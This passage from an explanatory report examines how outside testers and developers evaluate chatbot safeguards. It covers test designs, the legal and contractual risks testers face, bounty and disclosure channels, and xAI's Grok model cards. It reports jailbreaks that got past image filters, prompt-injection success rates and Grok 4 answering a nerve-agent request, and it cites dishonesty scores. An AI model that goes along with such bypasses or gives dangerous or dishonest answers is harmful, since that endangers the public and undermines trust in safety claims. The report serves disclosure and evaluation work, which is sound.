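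A tester can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy without publishing anything dangerous. The tester can give the developer the full conversations and account names in confidence, so that the developer can find its own records. A second team can repeat the work under the same secrecy rules. The tester can safely publish the number of requests, refusals and harmful answers for each product, how long each test took and the exact version names. The tester can also set a date for releasing the prompts, after companies have had time to fix the faults, and hold them back if they still work.

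Withholding the platforms' names is harder to justify. It keeps attackers from learning which chatbot is best for which kind of plan. But readers already know that all four failed, so the anonymity mainly prevents customers and legislators from linking each failure to a company.

### Other designs and what they can rank

GAO's test can't show which of the four failing chatbots was worst, even if GAO releases their names. Platforms A and C had different tasks, so any difference between them could be due to the scenario. Platforms A and B had the same task, but each had only one run, and the investigators changed their requests in response to what each chatbot said. All four also ended with the same result.

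Watchdogs and companies have used other test designs, with somewhat less depth than GAO's. In March 2026 the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland planning violence such as school shootings and synagogue bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, with advice on places to attack and weapons to use, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

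This design is much better for comparing products, because it covers more of them and produces a rate for each. If every chatbot gets the same questions and the same grading, large gaps between their rates are informative, but small ones are not. For example, a chatbot that assists in 25 of 50 responses has a 95 per cent interval of about 37 to 63 per cent, so its exact rank among ten chatbots would mean little.

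The supposed user's age makes the results more troubling but also harder to compare. Chatbots have different minimum ages, so a tester may have to register as an adult on one and as a child on another. A company may also know the user's age from the account or only from a remark in the conversation. The category "assisted" is also broader than GAO's. It could cover both a detailed suggestion about a weapon and a location shown on any map, so the share of "assisted" responses doesn't measure how many would have helped an attacker much.

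In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested a single chatbot, Grok, through three access points, with accounts for ages 13 to 17. This kind of test can show that a protection for teenagers works in one place and is missing in another, which a test of ten chatbots through one interface each would overlook. Repeating the requests from adult accounts would show whether the age setting changes anything. But the results can't show how Grok compares with its competitors unless someone tests them the same way.

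Cisco, a networking company that also sells security for AI systems, tested chatbots' responses to queries about biological weapons in July 2026. By keeping to one subject, a tester can ask enough questions to estimate how often safeguards fail on it, and developers such as xAI have set themselves numerical limits in this area. If each product receives the same queries, the results can rank them on biological weapons, but not on hacking or self-harm, where a company may use quite different safeguards. Answers about biology are also hard to grade, because students and researchers have good reasons to ask many questions that an attacker might ask. Cisco, like the two security companies that tested Grok 4 in 2025, has a commercial interest in alarming results.

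| Test | What the design is good for | Can it rank chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, four platforms | Showing that a persistent team can get a plan that experts find largely viable | No |
| CCDH and CNN, ten chatbots | Comparing how often chatbots help a supposed teenager plan violence | Roughly, if the questions and grading are the same for all |
| Common Sense Media, Grok only | Finding gaps between a single product's access points | No |
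| Cisco, biological weapons | Estimating how often a product answers queries on one subject | On that subject only, if every product gets the same queries |

GAO could adapt its test to rank chatbots, but this would take a lot of work. Investigators would have to run both scenarios several times on every platform, with the same time limit and in a random order because they get better with practice. Five runs of each scenario on each platform would make 40 tests, which could take up to 480 hours at 12 hours each, before any expert reviewed a plan. A fixed list of questions takes far less work and is easier to repeat, but a company that obtains the list can train its chatbot to refuse those questions without making it any better at resisting a person who adapts.

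## The rules outside testers work under and where they can report

GAO lost an account after its test but could still publish its report. An academic who needs their account for other research, or a freelancer who can't afford a lawyer, has more to lose. The companies' terms forbid much of what outside testers do, and American law is unclear about some of it. If the evidence includes sexual images of children, even keeping it may be illegal. Testers therefore have good reasons to hide their names or not publish.

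### What the terms forbid

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI has the same rule for businesses and API customers. A jailbreak clearly violates this rule. A plain request that ChatGPT should have refused doesn't bypass anything, although it may still fall under the general ban on harmful use.

Other parts of the terms rule out methods that careful testers rely on. Users must register with accurate information, so an adult who opens an account as a 13-year-old breaches them. Users may not extract output automatically, which seems to rule out using a script to submit the same question to the ChatGPT website 300 times. OpenAI can suspend or delete an account for a breach, or if it decides that someone's use could cause harm. The user can appeal to its support team. Users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic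 Area have separate terms.

Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a user's access for breaking its usage policy, and can block or modify the model's replies to requests that break it, according to ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic makes an exception to the policy's rules on hacking for security research that a system's owner has authorised or that falls within a bounty programme. This covers someone who uses Claude to test a computer network with permission, but doesn't obviously cover someone who asks Claude about nerve agents to see whether it refuses.

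Such bans were already common in March 2024, when Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found them in the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the accounts of an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures, without warning or refund. The lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

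This informal evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing. The researchers also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The evidence doesn't show how likely a tester is to lose an account, but the fear of losing one seems to be enough to change what people do. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who might choose milder attacks, test text instead of images, or share their results only with close contacts.

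### What the law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who enters a computer system without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues argue that AI developers could use these laws against testers, though they admit that applying the first to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. OpenAI made a related argument when the New York Times sued it, seeking to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

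In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy helps someone who looks for a way into a company's servers, but it may not help someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, because the chatbot's answer may not count as a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

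Sexual material involving children is a special case because good intentions may be no defence. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats both real and synthetic images as a matter of strict liability, meaning that someone can be guilty without intending harm. If a tester asks for such an image and the safeguards fail, the tester possesses it, and sending it to the developer as proof may also be illegal. A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect the tester from criminal prosecution. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic says it reports this material to law enforcement, including when AI generated it.

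Ordinary users should therefore not test child safety at all, and the anonymous Grok 4 user was right to leave it out. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked governments to issue clear rules for testing illegal content and to protect responsible testers where appropriate, if necessary by passing a law.

### Promises not to punish testers

Their main proposal was for companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue good-faith testers and would waive any terms that banned their research. In the technical part, it would promise not to penalise their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could run an open appeals process for people it had suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details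 confidential for 90 days.

The proposal would also have stopped companies from being the only judges of whether a tester had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, which made their existing promises much less useful to a critic.

OpenAI responded first. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour from security research to academic research on model safety. By November 2025, the rules of its security bounty on the platform Bugcrowd included a promise to protect research on "model issues", a category that includes jailbreaks. These rules take precedence over any other conflicting agreement, so they appear to override the ban in the ordinary terms.

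The protection applies only if testers keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Someone who tested ChatGPT and published the answers within days, as the anonymous user did with Grok 4, apparently wouldn't qualify. Testers therefore need the company's permission to publish criticism of it and remain protected, though confidentiality may be sensible for a jailbreak that still works.

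In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms, and support testers if someone else makes a claim against them. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but HackerOne's summary doesn't mention account suspensions, and the promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement doesn't name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

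### Where a report can go

A tester who decides to report a flaw must then find the right form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most channels recorded only the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the interface and the user's location. Only one channel gave guidance on child sexual abuse material.

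Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. If the same jailbreak works on four chatbots, the tester may have to fill in four different forms to warn their developers.

Several of the same researchers called in 2025 for standard flaw reports and coordinated disclosure, in which the tester and the affected companies agree when to publish. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, is their attempt to make this practical. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report. Otherwise they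 fill in at least six fields, and the tool produces a report in a standard format. They can download it without giving their name or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the tool, and several organisations have agreed to connect it to their own systems. It makes reports easier to send but can't ensure that companies read them. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

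### What bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a fault. OpenAI's security bounty offers between $200 and $6,500 for most faults and up to $20,000 for the most serious, and it rewarded 409 reports between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But someone who reports getting ChatGPT to explain how to do something seriously harmful normally earns nothing.

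| OpenAI's channel | Who it is for | Would a harmful answer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Researchers who follow its rules | Only if it also has a direct effect on security |
| Safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Generally not, though OpenAI considers exceptions |
| Private campaigns | Researchers whom OpenAI accepts | Yes, on the campaign's subject, such as biological risk |
| Model feedback form | Anyone with a problem to report | Yes, but without payment |

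The safety bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March, mainly covers faults in AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. For example, it pays for text that can hijack another user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks in general. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix, but not for one that only reveals information easily found with a search engine.

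OpenAI excludes harmful answers from its security bounty because, it says, they are not separate bugs that it can fix one at a time. That is a fair point, since a company could end up paying for thousands of rewordings of the same request. But the exclusion also affects how quickly reports get an answer. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days under its policy on security vulnerabilities, which also excludes jailbreaks.

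Anthropic runs a separate bounty for model safety, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) says the consequences of jailbreaks could become more significant as models improve. Under its disclosure policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists and to coordinate with the company on when to publish, CyberScoop reports.

### Mindgard's report to OpenAI

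Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported a problem with ChatGPT's images to OpenAI in May 2026. Its researcher Jim Nightingale had slightly altered a popular prompt for making funny pictures. The new version didn't ask for anything violent or sexual, but GPT-5.4 produced gory and sexualised images of adults. IBTimes UK reports that the BBC reviewed some of the images, so the finding doesn't rest entirely on Mindgard's word.

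The Nigerian business site Nairametrics summarised the BBC's story in *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026). Mindgard said that OpenAI first sent an automated reply and then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but Mindgard's researchers found that further small changes to the prompt still worked.

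OpenAI said publicly that "after investigating this trend" it had introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt. It also said that it uses automated systems and human review to find and block harmful material. In the parts of the statement that the two outlets quote, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes Mindgard's account of the May report, so Mindgard is the only source for the automated reply. By Mindgard's account, OpenAI seems to have tried a fix before the BBC became involved, so the report may have had some effect even though nobody at OpenAI wrote back. The timing suggests that the BBC's questions made OpenAI do more, but the company might already have been working on further safeguards.

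In an earlier case, Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January 2026 about another way to make sexualised images and published its findings 22 days later, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Mindgard had found a fault that let users put real people's faces on nude images. OpenAI said it had fixed this fault, but the researchers told the BBC that another method still worked. In the later case, the press had the story by 18 June, at most seven weeks after the report, and Mindgard's own post followed on 22 June, according to Malwarebytes. Both times, the public learned of the problem well before the end of the 90 days that OpenAI allows itself to authorise publication. Waiting longer would have given OpenAI more time to find a better fix but left users unaware of the problem.

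Mindgard also stopped testing early because of what it had already seen. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, thought more testing would probably have produced worse images. In July, after Mindgard found a similar problem in Grok, he said more bluntly that he suspected further testing would turn up "worse stuff that will trigger police at your door" (Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026)).

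When Axios tried the Grok prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that the prompt can work after repeated attempts, so the number of attempts matters here too. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios, so there is no company account to compare.

### How the rules shape the public record

These rules affect who publishes and what they publish. A security company can't earn much by reporting a jailbreak to OpenAI, but it can attract customers by announcing one publicly. A journalist can get an answer from a company's press office when a researcher gets an automated reply. An anonymous user has less to lose from a ban. Since most reporting channels don't accept anonymous reports, posting in public may also be the easiest way to stay anonymous. That fits the evidence about Grok 4, much of which came from an anonymous user and two companies that sell security services.

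Academics who depend on their chatbot accounts have a reason to test other models. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that much red teaming used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download and run them without risking a ban. As a result, the most careful measurements are often of small open models, and evidence about the products most people use often comes from less systematic tests.

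Some test results rarely become public. Participants in private bounty campaigns may find serious faults that outsiders never hear about, and a tester who gets only refusals has little to sell or report. Fear of prosecution also keeps testers from checking for some of the worst failures, so a lack of published evidence that a chatbot makes sexual images of children is almost no reason to think it doesn't.

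The number of public complaints about a company is also a poor guide to how safe its products are. A company that tolerates testers and lets them publish may attract more complaints than one that suspends them quickly, even if the tolerant company has better safeguards.

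## What a developer's claim to have tested for dangerous capabilities shows

Developers don't face the restrictions that outside testers do. A company can switch off its own safeguards, send a model as many requests as it likes and pay specialists to check the answers, so its evidence could be much better than anyone else's. But the company decides how much of that evidence to publish. In July 2025 xAI had published none for Grok 4, and outsiders had only a short statement from one of its advisers that tests had taken place.

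### The exchange of July 2025

By the middle of that month, safety researchers at two of xAI's competitors had criticised the release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, objected that xAI had published no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluations. He said that the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". He compared it unfavourably with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model he considered easy to jailbreak but which at least sometimes needed a jailbreak.

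Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's missing safety documentation "reckless", Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems with their own safety evaluations, but said they at least did something to assess safety before release and documented what they found, while xAI did not.

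Marks could not know whether that was literally true. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied to such claims on X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but Nolan reports that he gave no details of the results. Marks wondered publicly which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had done them properly, and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Fortune asked xAI whether a system card existed or would be published, and got no answer.

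Barak and Marks had a commercial reason to criticise xAI, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could check their main complaint for themselves by looking for a system card and finding none. They were also holding xAI to its own commitments as well as their employers' practices. Nolan notes that xAI had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments.

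Hendrycks had an interest too, but he was much better placed than the critics to know what xAI had done. He also co-wrote several of the tests that xAI later reported, including its main virology test, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood what a dangerous-capability evaluation is. His statement fairly answered anyone who said that xAI had run no such tests, but it didn't provide the results for people who wanted to see them.

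### How much weak safeguards reveal about testing

The anonymous Grok 4 tester and some of xAI's other critics took a bad product as evidence of a lack of testing. A short calculation shows how weak that inference can be. The figures are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones.

Imagine 200 developers, half of which run dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose that 30 per cent of those that test, and 60 per cent of those that don't, release a product with weak safeguards. That makes 90 weak products, 30 of them from developers that tested. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that a developer had or hadn't tested, and then found weak safeguards, should lower the chance of testing only to one in three:

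P(tested | weak) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

The answer depends on the ratio between the two rates. If the rates were 10 and 80 per cent, the chance would fall to one in nine. The ratio would be large if companies that test usually fix what they find, and small if safeguards depend mostly on other things, such as the effort a company puts into refusal training or whether it wants to sell a chatbot as "unfiltered", as xAI did.

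The same calculation can include Hendrycks's statement. Suppose an adviser would confirm testing in 90 per cent of the cases where it had happened, and would wrongly claim it in 15 per cent of the cases where it hadn't. Of the 90 developers with weak products, advisers would then vouch for 27 that had tested and 9 that hadn't, so the chance that a developer with an adviser's backing had tested rises to three in four. Readers who trust company advisers less will get a lower number. But a specific claim from a named expert, whose reputation would suffer if it were false, should usually change their estimate more than the weak product did.

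Even a reader who is certain that xAI ran tests can infer very little from that about how good they were. A developer can run a public multiple-choice test on its model with little more than some computing time, and then truthfully say that it has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

### What xAI published in August

xAI released Grok 4's model card on 20 August, 42 days after the model itself. It published a new safety policy with the same date, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025). This was three months late by the company's own timetable. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, had promised an update within three months, and it covered only future models that were not yet in development, so it may never have applied to Grok 4.

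xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards for the capability tests reported in the card. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that arise in virus laboratories, the model got 60 per cent of the questions right through the API and 71 per cent in its web version, while human experts score 22.1 per cent. xAI used only the questions without images, and doesn't say whether the experts' figure covers the same ones. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model scored 47 and 44 per cent, against 38.4 per cent for experts. The company ran no radiological or nuclear tests, saying that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

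The other results are answer rates with safeguards in place. xAI wrote thousands of requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes, and had another model judge whether Grok 4 refused them. The answer rate was 0.00 for both versions, and no higher than 0.01 when xAI added jailbreaks. Grok 4 did worse on AgentHarm, a public test in which a model can take actions with tools, where it complied with 14 per cent of malicious tasks without a jailbreak.

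xAI therefore never argued that Grok 4 knew too little to be dangerous. It called the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" the area of highest concern, and said it had added filters for biological weapons because of them. If a model knows almost nothing about viruses, a failed filter releases almost nothing. If it outscores virologists, a failed filter may release good advice. High exam scores don't prove that a novice could use the advice, but they do mean that more depends on the safeguards. Anyone who had taken Hendrycks's statement as reassurance about the July answers should have been less reassured once the results came out.

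The low answer rates can't show that the July report was wrong either, because xAI had added filters since then and says it tested the versions "now available to our customers".

Hendrycks implied that xAI ran all the capability tests before release, but the card gives no dates for them, so this also remains unconfirmed. xAI may have run some of them during the six weeks of criticism that followed the release.

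### One answer after the card

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, tried Grok 4 in the days after the card came out. He reported that it still complied with a one-sentence request for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. About a week later it no longer did. His quick tests suggested that xAI was now blocking some words in requests, and that the model itself sometimes refused when it detected a harmful purpose.

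An answer rate printed as 0.00 must be below 0.5 per cent, so if Stein-Perlman's request had been drawn at random from xAI's set, the chance of an answer would have been less than 1 in 200. He did get an answer, and there are several possible explanations.

He may have been lucky or tried many times. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, he would have needed 139 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one answer. He doesn't say how many he made, but 139 would be a lot for an informal check of such a blunt request. Luck looks a little more plausible if many people tried and only those who succeeded wrote about it. If 100 people made one attempt each, the chance of at least one answer would be about 39 per cent.

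Stein-Perlman guessed that xAI's test set was unrealistic and contained only requests that openly declare a wish to do harm. The card gives some support for this, since xAI describes the requests as showing "clear intent" and presents it as a strength that the model refuses only those. Someone who just asks for a procedure has declared no intent, even if an innocent reason is hard to imagine. If Grok 4 answered half of all requests phrased that way, a single answer would be at least 100 times as likely as under the published rate.

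This can't be the whole explanation, because the card also lists a filter for chemical weapons. A request for instructions to make a named nerve agent should have set off that filter, whatever the user's apparent motives. Perhaps the filter was poor, or Stein-Perlman was using a different version from the one xAI had tested. He noted that xAI seemed to have added instructions against misuse to the system prompt only in late August. If so, xAI may have published results for a system that some users didn't have yet.

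A mismatch in the test set or in the version is much more likely than luck, and both mismatches could easily have occurred together. Stein-Perlman doesn't name the interface he used for his check or reproduce the answer, so readers can't tell how much the model revealed. He was also already a critic of xAI. But he published under his own name, and xAI could have checked its records. The company does not appear to have replied to him publicly.

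Later evidence from xAI makes his guess about the test set seem more plausible. In April 2026 the company reported a different test, in which an automated auditor builds detailed scenarios to push a model into bad behaviour. Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19 per cent of the chat scenarios, whereas xAI had measured 0 per cent for the same model on another misuse test. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the 19 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary harmful requests succeed.

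### What the 1-in-20 threshold leaves open

xAI's 1-in-20 limit comes from the August framework. xAI built the set of restricted queries with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. It's useful to have a number at all, because a company that names one in advance can't easily decide afterwards that whatever it measured was good enough.

The card doesn't report whether Grok 4 met the limit. The published answer rates cover the broad set of criminal requests, and Stein-Perlman pointed out that xAI left out the rate for the restricted queries. He also noticed that the framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks, which matters because a system could refuse nearly every plain query and still answer most of the disguised ones.

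Stein-Perlman's more basic objection was to relying on a fixed list of queries. A user who finds a jailbreak that works on every query can keep using it, so the system's performance against other attacks no longer matters. Even without a jailbreak, a limit of 1 in 20 is generous to someone who asks many questions. A system that answers 4.9 per cent of restricted queries would answer at least one out of 20 about 63 per cent of the time, if the queries were independent. He wanted xAI to have people attack its safeguards, publish the results, and plan how to notice and fix successful attacks. The card has results for stock jailbreaks but none from people trying to break the system.

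xAI's framework also set a second limit, requiring a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. Grok 4 scored 43 per cent. About a week later, according to Stein-Perlman, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that exceeded the limit with a rate of 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those considerations are reasonable, but the framework contained no exceptions for them.

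He also found that by 22 August xAI had removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from the card, without announcing the change or updating the document's date. The original version attributed some tests of Grok 4's hacking ability to the institute. The new version kept the conclusion that third-party testing showed Grok 4 was worse at complete cyberattacks than a human professional. Stein-Perlman said he didn't know what had happened. There may be an innocent reason, such as a disagreement over wording or permission. But xAI relied on this finding to justify having no special filters for hacking, and readers could no longer tell who had made it.

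### How the later cards compare

xAI has published more detailed cards since then. The table shows the main results from five of them, with capability scores in the second column and failures to refuse in the other three.

| Model and date of card | Virology test, safeguards off | Harmful requests answered | Answered under jailbreaks | AgentHarm tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 60% (API), 71% (web) | 0% (English only) | 0–1% | 14% |
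| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 61% | 5–7% | 0–2% | 4–14% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 54% | 0% | 0–2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 65.5% | 1.1% | 0.73% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 67.4% | 0.93% | 0.04–3.9%, depending on the test | Not reported |

The "English only" note comes from a correction in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The August card had described requests in six languages, but xAI later found it had evaluated only the English ones. For Grok 4.1 it ran all six and got answer rates of 5 and 7 per cent for the model's two modes. The original 0.00 was therefore no evidence about Arabic, in which the anonymous tester had obtained extremist propaganda. xAI deserves credit for admitting the mistake, since no outsider could have found it in a private test. The mistake also shows why published numbers need checking even when nobody is trying to mislead.

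That November card was the first of these to measure the input filter separately. The filter missed 3 per cent of direct requests for restricted biology and none for restricted chemistry. When xAI added text designed to get requests past the filter, the misses rose to 20 and 12 per cent. Those figures are well above 1 in 20, but they don't show a breach of the limit, because the model may refuse a request that the filter lets through. If the two safeguards failed independently, a 20 per cent miss rate and a 2 per cent answer rate would leave 0.4 per cent of requests answered. However, wording that gets a request past the filter may well get the model to answer it too, and xAI didn't report how often both failed on the same request.

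xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) went some way towards meeting Stein-Perlman's complaint about red teaming. Outside evaluators tested where the model would refuse, with a focus on catastrophic risks. But xAI doesn't name them or report what they found, and they worked on an early snapshot, not the released model.

Some of the company's own results had become worse. Grok 4.20 answered 30 per cent of AgentHarm tasks. Attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4. xAI nevertheless concluded that its training could "greatly improve" resistance to attack. The card also repeats verbatim the November claim that the input filter refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemistry and biology, this time without figures. It lists Grok 4's virology score as 55 per cent instead of 60, without explanation.

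xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains its test conditions much better. It says which tests ran without safeguards and reports refusals separately. The harmful requests in its tests include some with well-hidden intent, which the 2025 set apparently lacked, and the jailbreaks include attacks over several messages. With every safeguard on, the model refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology queries and 96.7 per cent of dangerous chemistry queries. Readers needed figures like these in August 2025 to check the 1-in-20 limit, which both results would have met.

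It's less clear which customers get that protection. xAI writes that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters, and that Grok 4.6 has them on "some deployment surfaces". A refusal rate measured with all the safeguards on doesn't apply to a product that lacks one of them.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) begins with a list of changes, including corrected results for hacking, self-harm and honesty. That is a clear improvement on the silent edit of 2025, though the list doesn't give the old figures. The card also credits a named outside company, Scale AI, with the test of radiological and nuclear refusals. On dangerous biology and chemistry queries, Grok 4.6 refused 100 per cent, but xAI doesn't say how many queries there were. On the StrongREJECT requests, the share answered rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent. Without the counts, readers can't tell how much the first result rules out or whether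 the second was chance.

xAI also tested competitors on its own set of hacking requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of the harmful and dual-use ones (dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful purposes), compared with 22.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers deserve caution, because xAI decided which requests a chatbot should refuse, and its competitors may allow some of them on purpose.

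The thresholds have become harder to check. xAI states that Grok 4.6 falls below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, and concludes that the model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Its virology score is about three times that of human experts, so it would be useful to know what score would exceed the threshold. The card cites xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. It says xAI reviews "risk tiers" and adds safety margins before accepting a risk, but its sections on weapons and on accepting risk contain neither the 1-in-20 limit nor any other figure. As recently as December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) said that it outlined quantitative thresholds.

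The conclusion about uplift is also limited to people who already have training, while much of the worry about chatbots is that they could help people who don't.

### What to ask about any such claim

xAI was unusual in 2025 because it released a leading model with no card at all. It was not the only company with poor reporting. OpenAI and Google had both released models before the accompanying cards, and Nolan cites a review from that summer by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, which found that no major developer was adequately addressing the dangers of advanced AI. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much better evaluations than xAI, but he had also argued that AI companies' reports mostly failed to support their claims.

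Published standards can help readers judge companies by the same rules. Under STREAM (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should disclose what they tested, how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. A reader who has only a model card or a post on X can look for much the same information by asking six questions.

1. **Which tests did the company run?** A company that says only that it "ran evaluations" could mean a multiple-choice exam or a study of uplift with hundreds of participants, like Amazon's.

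2. **Which version did it test, and when?** Tests before release can affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. Tests afterwards can only lead to repairs. The version matters as much as the date, and a good report also says which system prompt was in place, as Anthropic's does for Claude Fable 5.1.

3. **Were the safeguards on or off?** A good report has results for both, and lists which safeguards were running. Anthropic's refusal figures for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's jailbreak figures for Astra leave out the filters used in the real products, while xAI's weapons figures for Grok 4.5 include everything. Setting those three side by side would make xAI look better for a reason that has nothing to do with the models.

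4. **How hard did the testers try?** Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. It includes giving the model suitable tools, good instructions and several attempts. A high score is informative even if the testers made little effort, because the model has shown that it can do the task. A low score after little effort shows almost nothing. Grok 4's virology results are therefore more solid than the finding that it was worse than professional hackers. The 11-point gap between its API and web scores in virology, which xAI doesn't explain, shows that the set-up can matter a lot.

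5. **What result would have changed the company's decision?** *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers with published policies and lists capability thresholds among the things they share. These are levels of ability at which a company says it will need new protections. Thresholds are only useful to outsiders if they are specific and the company keeps to them. xAI's February draft had example thresholds for hacking, and Grok 4's scores were well above them, according to Stein-Perlman, though he found it unclear whether they applied before or after safeguards. The August framework dropped them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight companies' policies with the European Union's code of practice, which asks for "clear and measurable thresholds" and an explanation of how they guide decisions.

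6. **Who checked?** The best answer names an outside evaluator, describes what access it had, and links to a report that the evaluator wrote itself. An unnamed third party adds much less, because nobody can ask it whether the company has summarised its findings fairly. An evaluator with inside access may also catch honest mistakes, such as xAI's untested languages or the filters that Anthropic had left off for its contractors.

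## Tests by evaluators who have the developer's cooperation

An outside evaluator with access beyond the consumer product can answer questions that screenshots and model cards leave open. But the company usually decides who gets this access, how long it lasts, and what the evaluator may publish. So a reader needs to know both what the evaluator found and how much of the test the company controlled.

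### What more access settles

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, written by Stephen Casper and 20 co-authors in January 2024, made an early case against relying on outside queries alone. At the time, developers who invited auditors in mostly let them send requests, read replies and see a model card. One objection, which bears directly on safeguards, is that an auditor with only this access can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

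xAI's figures for Grok 4.1 show why this matters. The company reported how often the filter missed a request and how often the model answered one, but not how often both failed on the same request. An evaluator who sees the filter's verdict on each request as well as the model's reply can just count. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access.

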